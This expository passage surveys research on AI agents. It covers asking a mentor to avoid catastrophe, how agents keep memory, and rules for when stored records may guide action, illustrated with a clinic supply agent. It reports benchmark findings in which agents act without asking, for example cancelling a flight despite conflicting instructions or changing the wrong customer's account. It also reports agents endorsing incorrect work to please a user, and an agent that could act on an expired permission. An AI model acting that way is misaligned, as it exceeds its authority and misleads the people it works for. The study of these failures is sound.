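An agent can get the missing knowledge from a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do in the present situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. At each step $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance that this step causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

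$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

An agent maximizing a sum of rewards can make up for a bad step later, but in a product, a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. Small risks also accumulate, so to have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, the agent must keep the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and the aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in reality it can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

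The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was right in situation $x'$, using it in a similar situation $x$ adds little risk. Formally, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$, where $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ is a constant.

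Even with this assumption, their general result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, regret goes to 1 in the worst case, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof describes situations as points on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, where it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is roughly 1 in 77,000.

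The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a *learnable* class, which excludes such arbitrary patterns. Suppose the agent knows that the clinic's manager reorders gloves whenever stock is below some fixed number between 0 and 100. There are 101 possible rules. If the agent always follows the majority of the rules that still fit, and learns the right answer each time, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. It can make at most six mistakes. (The general definition uses two standard measures of how complicated a class of rules is, the Littlestone and VC dimensions. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be sufficiently spread out.)

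For a learnable class, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero. It learns the mentor's rule from occasional random questions, which limits the number of mistakes. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action, which limits the damage from each mistake.

### Earning reward as well

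An agent can avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper extends the theory to agents that must also earn reward, in multichain environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It measures regret by comparing the agent's reward with the mentor's when each follows its own path from the same start. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore incurs regret even if it acts as well as possible in Hell. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a harder problem into an easier one that already has a solution.

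1. Standard algorithms learn a rule when someone reveals the correct action at every step. The agent runs such an algorithm but asks at random, on average $k$ times in $T$ steps, and learns only from those answers.
2. The agent follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. This keeps the total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, at roughly $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Here $n$ is the dimension, the number of quantities that describe a situation.
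3. The same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

The last step is the least obvious. An agent can earn less than the mentor by choosing worse actions or by ending up in worse states. Since the agent never observes the risks, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee from step 2 holds for every admissible way of defining them. Plaut and colleagues can therefore define "catastrophe" so that it captures the agent drifting away from the states the mentor would reach. They show that the regret in reward is at most $T + 1$ times the extra risk. Multiplying $T$ by $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ gives regret of about

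$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

and the number of questions has the same exponent. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

How much less often depends on $n$. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimension $n$ | Exponent | Bound after a million steps | Steps until the bound is a tenth of $T$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
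| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 200 | 401/402 | 966,000 | $10^{402}$ |

With one dimension and ten decisions a day, the clinic's agent would need almost three years before the bound fell to one question in ten steps. With one dimension for each of the 200 items in the catalogue, the guarantee has no practical value, because the agent needs an answered example near every situation it might meet. Covering a line of length 1 with examples 0.1 apart takes about 10 examples, but covering a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes about 10 billion. The guarantee gives only upper bounds, so the algorithm may do better on easy problems. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting with a record of past decisions, which the clinic has in its old orders, would help considerably.

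### Two other kinds of mentor guarantee

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps. In that model, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. It takes an action on its own only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in any state. The agent can outperform the mentor because it learns which of the safe actions is best. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which corresponds to planning about 10,000 steps ahead, the number of questions is on the order of 10 and the regret is on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

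Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow infinitely many hypotheses in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent adds world models in order of probability until the set covers a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across that set. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better, and always asks when every option has a worst case of zero. Its value eventually at least matches the mentor's from the same position, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

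They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event for the first time, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. For any event $E$ in a broad class, there is a model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, this model fits every observation as well as the truth does. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set. The worst case for causing $E$ is then always zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

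The required $\beta$ may be extremely close to 1. If the agent initially gives this doomsday model a probability of one in a million, the bound guarantees 99% safety only when $\beta$ is at least 0.99999999. The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened, and it no longer protects against $E$ once the mentor has caused $E$.

| | Hypotheses or states | Requirement for the mentor | Main limitation |
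| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kosoy | Finitely many of both | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Real environments rarely fit a short list |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any countable set of models that includes the truth | Does not cause the catastrophe | No time limits, and computing the policy is infeasible in general |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Infinitely many states | Follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable class | Slow in high dimensions |

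### The assumptions at the clinic

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state, but the clinic's agent has a stock count from Friday that may be wrong. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that if everything an agent can read is the same in two worlds, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. The clinic's agent therefore can't limit its recount requests to the times when the count is wrong. If it asks because such counts are wrong 10% of the time, it will also ask when the count is right. Treating the agent's belief or full history as the state would restore observability, but that state would have a much higher dimension.

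These theories assume that the mentor answers immediately and that asking has no drawback. But a manager who is asleep at 3 a.m. may not answer until eight, when the second supplier may have sold out. Asking early can reduce the delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents that share one person's attention and finds that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, since the person can answer while it works, although its questions then compete with those of other agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that timing matters most before an irreversible step, because help can recover less once the agent has committed to it.

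The agent also needs a good mentor, because low regret means only that the agent does about as well as the manager. If the manager overorders every spring, the agent may too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application altogether if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

Recognising unfamiliar situations is probably the hardest requirement. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem, yet their algorithms need exact distances between the present situation and earlier ones. An email from a fraudster who copies a supplier's usual wording may look closer to past orders than a genuine email in a new format. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that hand difficult tasks to a stronger model. The harm from handing over at the wrong time depends on how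 accurately the agent estimates its own chance of success, and the main failure is that the agent is confident when it is wrong.

Finally, similar situations must call for similar actions. This holds for gloves, where 26 boxes and 27 boxes require nearly the same decision. It fails at thresholds, such as when the clinic can buy a batch of test kits with 500 dollars left but not with 499. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the situation would place such cases far apart, for example by recording whether the clinic can afford the kits. The agent needs distances that reflect this description, but not the description itself.

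### Do language models ask at the right moments?

In tests from early 2026, agents often didn't ask for help when they needed it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could get each fact by asking a simulated person a specific question. Models completed 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts from the start, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

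These low rates partly reflect the design, since missing one fact is enough to fail. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts. If it had the same independent chance of obtaining each fact, then on a task missing four facts it would obtain all of them in only 14% of attempts. GPT-5.4 obtained 23% of the missing facts, so it usually guessed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions led a much smaller model to ask better questions and complete more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database tasks.

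*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are more careful when an action changes something, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

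The models correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where the task was to change something and 61.8% where it was only to report information, so they were no more careful when the task involved a change. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures.

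Newer models do better when they get a clear signal. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks such as cancelling a named customer's reservation when two reservations matched. In one version, the search showed only one reservation but reported two matches. Across 36 earlier models, agents acted anyway in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked up the other reservation every time and never went ahead.

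When the search returned only one reservation, with no sign of another, these three models acted in 93 to 100% of runs. The limit that Zhao and colleagues prove means that better judgement can't fix this without making the agent hesitate just as often when there really is only one reservation.

Agents can also ask for help too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that giving coding agents a tool for handing a problem to a person made several models much less likely to continue until they ran out of steps. But when a fault would have disappeared after two failed attempts, one model sometimes gave up early, and its success rate fell from 70% to 64%.

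Changing the tools may help more than asking the model to be careful. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search also required the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched, task completion stayed close to its level without the added customer. The clinic could require an order number before its agent cancels anything, so that the agent can tell two similar vaccine orders apart.

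## How an agent keeps memory between sessions

Memory lets an agent distinguish situations that look alike now but call for different actions because of what happened earlier. For example, a shelf with ten boxes of gloves looks the same whether or not the clinic's agent ordered forty more yesterday, so the agent has to remember the order to avoid placing it again.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with Battleship, a game in which the player fires at hidden ships on a grid. Without a record of its earlier shots, a Claude Opus model kept firing at the squares it considered the best opening. On average, it tried only 2.8 different squares per game and scored 0.375 hits. A much weaker model scored 2.6 hits because its more random choices covered 16.5 squares. The experiment used only eight boards per condition, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But any agent that always chooses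 the same action for the same view will repeat a mistake until the view changes.

### Beliefs and stored text

The ideal memory for an agent is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible current states of the world, but language-model agents store selected text instead. With a belief state, an agent managing a clinic's supplies can lower its estimate of the glove stock each day to account for expected use, even without a new observation, whereas a note that says "30 boxes on Friday" will be unchanged three weeks later. Whoever writes the note also has to guess which details later decisions will depend on.

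Researchers describe agents' memory using terms from psychology. *Episodic memory* holds particular events, such as an email that arrived on 3 March. *Semantic memory* holds general facts, such as a supplier's delivery day. *Procedural memory* holds ways of doing things, such as the steps for placing an order on a supplier's website. Episodic memory is unrelated to episodic environments, where an agent doesn't need to remember earlier episodes.

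### Where agents store what they remember

**The context window.** The model can use only what is in its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the harness usually has a model summarise the older text and continues with the summary, a process engineers call compaction. A later compaction summarises the summary. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 48% chance of surviving seven. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this selection of what to keep as irreversible and often lossy, though a harness can keep the full transcript elsewhere. Even within the window, models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than of information near either end, according to a finding cited by Ding and colleagues.

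**Stores searched by similarity.** A program can also save passages outside the window and search them later. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. To search, the program turns the query into a vector $q$, computes

$$\text{sim}(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

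for each stored vector $v$, and puts the passages with the highest scores into the window.

An old passage can drop out of the results even if nobody changes or deletes it. Suppose the program returns the three highest-scoring passages, and a note about glove deliveries scores 0.71 for the query "order gloves". If the agent later saves notes on glove sizes, prices and a product recall that score 0.74, 0.78 and 0.80, the delivery note falls to fourth place and the agent no longer sees it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a fact is current. In one study that Ding and colleagues cite, standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15 to 40% of the time when the facts kept changing.

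In paging, an operating system keeps the data a program is using in fast memory and moves the rest to disk. MemGPT (2023) applied this idea to language models, with the context window as the fast memory and an external store as the disk. Ding and colleagues credit it with pioneering this approach, but note that it had no principled rule for what to keep in the window beyond how recent the text was and how much room was left.

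**Notes and task lists.** An agent can keep a file of facts and open tasks, which the harness loads at the start of each run. People can easily read and correct it. The agent doesn't need to search the file while it is short, but eventually has to shorten it as it grows, which risks losing details just as compaction does.

**Knowledge graphs with dates.** A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a supplier and its delivery time. Ding and colleagues describe Engram, a system that stores both when each fact was true and when the system recorded it. Suppose a supplier writes on 10 June that its deliveries have taken nine days since 1 June. Engram keeps the old two-day delivery time but marks it as ending on 1 June. Someone who asks why the agent was still expecting two-day deliveries on 5 June can then see that it had not yet received the news.

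**Skills.** *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that can include planning, a sequence of tool calls, checks and recovery from errors. An agent that has learned to fill in a supplier's order form can save the steps and repeat them until the form changes.

Developers can also store memory in the model's weights by training it on the agent's experience. The model can then use what it has learned without searching for it, and may apply it to new cases. But it is hard to find, correct or delete a single fact in the weights, and training on new tasks can worsen performance on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, reduces this damage.

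### From a supplier's email to an order

Agents usually combine several of these mechanisms, and a detail can disappear at each step. Suppose the clinic's glove supplier announces a new rule on 3 March. Orders placed by noon on Thursday will arrive the following Tuesday, but in weeks with a public holiday the deadline is noon on Wednesday.

1. *Reading.* The email wakes the agent, and the harness puts the full text into the context window. The agent has all the details.
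2. *Writing.* Before the run ends, the agent saves the note "Gloves: order by Thursday noon, arrives Tuesday." It leaves out the exception because no holiday is near.
3. *Consolidation.* In April the agent tidies its notes. The dressings supplier also delivers on Tuesdays but accepts orders until Friday, so the agent merges the two notes into "Gloves and dressings: order by end of week, arrives Tuesday."
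4. *Retrieval.* On a Wednesday morning in June, in a week with a public holiday, the glove count is low. The harness searches the store, and the merged note is the last of the three that it returns.
5. *Use.* The agent decides to wait until Friday and order gloves and dressings together. The gloves arrive a week late.

The first loss moved the deadline from Wednesday to Thursday, and the second moved it to Friday. Each note looked reasonable when the agent wrote it. The original email was in the mailbox throughout, but the merged note gave the agent no reason to look for it.

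*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides an agent's use of memory into four tests: whether the memory still holds the information, whether the agent can retrieve it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the result. If the agent passes each test 90% of the time, given that it passed the earlier ones, it passes all four about 66% of the time.

Agents often fail the third test. On the hardest tasks in *When Does Memory Help?*, one memory system retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) addresses the problem by adding a second agent that reminds the first of relevant facts during the task. The reminders helped most when they brought back a specific fact just as the first agent was about to ignore it. In an airline task, for example,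 a reminder of the fare rules prevented an invalid change to a basic-economy ticket.

### Tests of recall and tests of action

Early benchmarks tested memory by asking questions about long conversations. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of agents at work, which contain tables, code and error messages. Its 2,496 questions cover tasks such as web browsing, programming and games. GPT-5.2 answered 72% correctly. With a smaller model, many memory systems did worse than the same model reading the full record, because they had lost necessary details in compression or retrieved the wrong passages. The best memory system, which the researchers designed to track causes and effects, answered 57% correctly.

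An agent can answer a question about a fact and still fail to recall it when a task depends on it. *DolphinBench* (2026) therefore tests memory with tasks instead of questions. It simulates years of conversation between a user and an agent, then gives the agent tasks whose correct actions depend on details from that history. The best agent completed 70.67% of the tasks.

Neither score reveals how much an agent gains from its memory, because that requires a comparison with the same agent without it.

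### When memory helps

Memory should help most when the agent needs something it cannot work out or look up. *Magnolia* (2026), a case study of a chemistry agent, supports this. In one task, the agent had to configure a simulation according to the project's own conventions. It passed all 10 checks in each of four runs with memory. Without memory, one of the models passed only 1 check in one run and 4 in another. The researchers took the correct answers from the memory, so the task measured whether the agent followed the conventions, not whether the conventions were good.

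*AdMem* (2026) found that long-term memory made agents perform worse at first, but later improved their performance when they met similar tasks again.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning in six areas, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. Each test is a series of problems with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only through experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. An agent that remembers what the tables contain can skip most of the exploration.

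The researchers compared each system's results when it kept its accumulated state with its results when they reset it before each problem, and averaged over five runs of each series. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{kept}} - r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{reset}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average reward. An agent that scores 0.40 with resets and 0.55 without them, on a scale up to 1, has a gain of 25%. The table gives the results for some of the 12 systems. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons.

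| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

All 12 systems improved on average. One of the clearest gains came on a task that closely matches the theoretical role of memory. The agent had to list the radio transmitters in a frequency band, but many were silent during any one scan, so it had to remember them from earlier scans.

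Keeping the full history generally worked better than using the specialised memory systems, although Mem0 matched it on gain and the margins of error are wide. The series had at most 90 problems, whereas an agent that works for years will eventually have too much history to fit in its context window.

### When memory makes an agent worse

The survey by Ding and colleagues cites *AMA-Bench* and a study by Asawa and colleagues as evidence that simple baselines can beat memory systems. The baseline in both studies is an agent that sees its full history, so they show that selecting and compressing text can be worse than keeping all of it, but not that an agent would be better off remembering nothing. The survey's strongest evidence for remembering nothing is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

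Zhang and colleagues studied agents that turn their experience into written lessons and keep rewriting the lessons as they gain more. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds.

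Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved makes some decline likely by chance. But in a larger experiment with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of updates to 38.5% after ten. Both figures are for agents with memory, so the choice of puzzles can't easily explain the difference.

In the next experiment, stronger models that could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes had a similar problem.

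| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the peak is expected, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their scores without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 remained 8 points above its own. *Hippo* (2026) reports that other memory systems also improved at first and then fell below an agent with no memory.

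To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do during each update. With ordinary rewriting, its accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. Accuracy was 50.0% when it could add new lessons but not change old ones, and 64.0% when it could also delete old ones. It was 70.0% when the model could only add lessons and could not see the old ones while writing. Keeping the original records without writing any lessons gave 76.6%. Most of the damage therefore came from rewriting and from building new lessons on faulty old ones, though some information was already missing from the first version of the lessons.

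The faulty lessons often combined experiences that did not belong together or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, as in the clinic's merged note. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives another example of a missing condition, in which agents that remembered a user's request for kindness later endorsed incorrect work.

Agents can still benefit from tidying their memory, despite these results. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compared an agent that maintained its store of lessons with one that did not, across 400 tasks. Maintenance lowered the success rate by one point in the first 100 tasks but raised it by eight in the last 100. The maintained store also ended with fewer lessons, which fits the finding that deletion can help.

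Small average effects of memory should be interpreted with particular caution. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), agents with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that an agent without memory had failed, but failed 15 to 21 tasks that the agent without memory had solved. When the agent without memory was run twice, each run solved about 18 tasks that the other failed, so chance alone could explain these differences. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares agents that learn from experience with frozen versions of the same agents. The learning agents scored 3.46 points higher on average, but 1.68 points lower when the researchers excluded one group of tasks.

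### Keeping old knowledge and learning new things

An agent that readily changes its memory adapts quickly but may discard something it still needs. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge).

A simple estimate of delivery time shows why no setting is always best. Suppose the clinic's agent updates its estimate $\hat{d}$ after a delivery that took $d$ days, using

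$$\hat{d}_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{d}_{\text{old}} + \alpha d$$

If an agent estimates that a delivery takes two days and the next one takes nine, its estimate rises to 2.7 days with $\alpha = 0.1$ and to 5.5 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The smaller $\alpha$ is better if a snowstorm caused the delay. But if the supplier has moved its warehouse and every delivery now takes nine days, an agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ needs seven deliveries to move its estimate more than halfway from two days to nine.

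Asawa and colleagues measured stability and plasticity by changing the environment partway through a series of problems. Gains on the first problem after a change indicate stability, because only old knowledge can help there. Gains on the following problems indicate plasticity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Systems that kept the full history adapted fairly quickly, but the one using GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. In the database task, the table names changed halfway through, and a common failure was to keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that the answers were wrong.

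Where the agent stores its knowledge affects how it forgets. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent could store only a limited number of skills. When its tasks changed from geometry to number theory, new skills gradually overwrote useful geometry skills. An unlimited store avoids overwriting, but old entries can still rank too low in search results for the agent to see them. Dates help the agent choose between an old fact and a new one, but it cannot tell from a date whether a delay in March was a one-off.

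The clinic could sensibly keep all supplier emails and use the agent's notes as an index, with each note linked to the email it came from. An error in a note would then leave the original intact. The agent would still have to open the email before ordering, and in June it would have had to do so by noon on Wednesday.

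## When stored memory may guide action, and how it is repaired

An agent can retrieve the right email in time and still lack permission to act on it. Suppose the clinic's manager emails the agent on 3 February that it may order up to 800 dollars of gloves and dressings without asking, until 31 March. On 10 April, the agent wants to buy 700 dollars of dressings and recalls the email word for word, but the permission expired ten days earlier.

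The agent would get full marks on a test of recall, but that does not establish whether it may act on a record, which can change even while the record stays the same.

### Six questions about a stored record

Ding and colleagues describe a stored record as

$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle$$

where $v$ is the content and $\tau$ is a time stamp. The six letters in between stand for the answers to six questions.

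| Property | Question | Answer for the manager's permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority ($a$) | What permits this record to influence an action? | The manager's right to spend the supplies budget |
| Scope ($c$) | For which users, tasks, tools and period may the agent use it? | Gloves and dressings, up to 800 dollars, until 31 March |
| Mutability ($m$) | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, or does it fade with time? | Only the manager can change it |
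| Provenance ($p$) | Where did it come from, and how has it changed since? | An email of 3 February, copied unchanged |
| Recoverability ($r$) | Can people find and reverse what followed from it? | Every order under it carries its number |
| Actionability ($k$) | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy |

Most memory systems explicitly store only the content of a memory. The clinic's agent might have saved "Gloves and dressings up to 800 dollars: no approval needed", which leaves out the end date and the source.

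The answers depend on one another. Provenance helps establish authority, since the permission would be worthless if a supplier had written the email. Actionability determines how strict the other requirements should be. A wrong note about a nurse's favourite brand does little harm, but a faulty procedure for placing orders can do harm every time the agent runs it.

### Five invariants

An invariant is a property that every change to a system must preserve. Ding and colleagues propose five for an agent's memory, and the clinic's agent could violate each of them:

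- *Authority monotonicity.* A record may influence an action only while a current authority covers it, and that authority may shrink but never silently grow back. The agent violates this if it buys the dressings on 10 April.
- *Scope non-expansion.* No step may silently widen where a record applies. One doctor asks for latex-free gloves in her own room. The agent shortens this to "the clinic uses latex-free gloves" and buys them for everyone.
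- *Provenance preservation.* A summary must keep enough of a record's origin for someone to check and correct it. A sales representative claims that a test kit keeps for two years. The agent's summary leaves out who made the claim, so the agent later treats it as an established fact.
- *Deletion propagation.* Deleting a record must also remove it from summaries, embeddings and other copies. A nurse who once accepted a delivery at home asks the agent to delete her address. The agent deletes its note but not its summary of delivery instructions, and in August a courier turns up at her door.
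- *Rollback traceability.* Every action must keep a link to the records behind it. In June a nurse notices that the agent has used the wrong pack size for bandages since March, and nobody can tell which orders relied on it.

An agent that wipes its memory after every task satisfies all five automatically, but a persistent agent needs software that enforces them. Even with that software, the agent can make poor decisions, such as ordering far too many gloves under a valid permission.

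### From writing to rollback

Ding and colleagues divide the life of a record into ten stages. If everything worked, the manager's permission would go through them as follows:

1. *Observe.* The agent reads the email.
2. *Write.* It saves the permission with its source, scope and end date, in a holding area where the record cannot yet influence any action.
3. *Validate.* A program checks that the email came from the manager and that the manager may grant such a permission. It then activates the record.
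4. *Organise.* The agent files the record with other spending rules, without merging it with rules for other goods.
5. *Retrieve.* On 10 March the dressings run low. The search returns the permission because it covers dressings and is still in force.
6. *Act.* The agent places an order for 700 dollars and attaches the record's number to it.
7. *Update.* On 15 March the manager lowers the limit to 600 dollars. A new record replaces the old one, which the agent keeps as history.
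8. *Forget.* In April the manager asks the agent to delete the expired permission. The agent removes every copy from its memory and leaves a marker that the record existed.
9. *Audit.* In May an accountant asks why nobody approved the March order. The number on the order leads to the marker, and from there to the email in the manager's own mailbox.
10. *Roll back.* The accountant finds that the manager could only authorise 500 dollars per order. The clinic looks up every order with that number and returns the unopened boxes.

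Many memory systems have no separate validation stage, so a new record can guide actions immediately.

Keeping the old version in step 7 lets the agent answer questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026), a study of outdated memories, allows an agent to cite an old record as evidence of what used to be true, but scores it as an error if the agent presents the record as current.

### Why deleting a record is not enough

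The agent can copy the nurse's address from one email into a note, a summary, a saved prompt and a procedure that fills in delivery forms. The memory store may also hold an embedding of each text. Deleting the note leaves all the rest in place. Some memory systems "forget" by ranking old records lower, but the right query can still retrieve them.

To delete the address everywhere, the agent needs links from each derived record, such as a summary, to its sources. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that first withdraws everything derived from the deleted record, then releases new versions only after checking them. The clinic's agent would stop using its delivery summary, rewrite it from the remaining emails, and check it before using it again.

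Current memory systems seem to be poor at updating the records that depend on a changed record. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark in which memory systems succeeded at only 3% of the tasks that required this.

Deletion also conflicts with auditing. Some designs keep a permanent log that nobody can alter, which is useful for an accountant but prevents the clinic from erasing the nurse's address. The clinic could log only that a record existed and which orders used it, but an auditor could then no longer check the record's content.

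Commercial assistants give users some control over memory. According to Ding and colleagues' reading of the public documentation, ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but must delete chat history, files and connected apps separately. The documentation for such products rarely describes a way to see which memories derive from others, or to trace an action back to the memory that influenced it.

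### What rollback can restore

"Rollback" can mean correcting an agent's memory, reversing its actions, or undoing the harm they caused. The clinic's agent can correct the bandage pack size in its notes almost instantly if it kept the old version. If an order is only partly complete, the agent can take *compensating actions*, such as cancelling the delivery and requesting a refund, but these need the supplier's cooperation and may not restore exactly what the clinic had before. If the clinic ran out of bandages and turned patients away, changing the agent's memory will not restore their missed appointments.

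Restoring an agent's memory can also make a used approval appear unused. Suppose the manager approves a single order for 650 dollars and the agent places it at ten o'clock. At noon an engineer restores the agent's memory to its state at nine-thirty, before the approval was used, and the agent orders again. An idempotency key does not prevent this if the restored agent creates a new order with a new key. The clinic therefore needs to record used approvals and completed payments somewhere that the restoration does not alter.

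### Outdated records that override new evidence

An agent may have to infer that a record is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that then plans a week of bicycle commutes has failed to infer it.

Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid the two relevant conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. For each scenario, they asked directly whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and, without mentioning either fact, asked for advice that depended on the new situation.

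| System | Recognised the outdated fact | Rejected a question that assumed it | Adapted its advice | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

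Gemini usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it, but it answered most questions that assumed the fact as if it were still true. For example, a manager might ask the clinic's agent to "use the usual two-day delivery", which assumes an outdated fact if the supplier has since moved its warehouse.

Poor retrieval does not explain most of these failures. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact. When it did, it still answered wrong 99% of the time. LightMem had often compared the old and new records when the new one arrived, but it classified only 3.3% of the old ones as needing an update.

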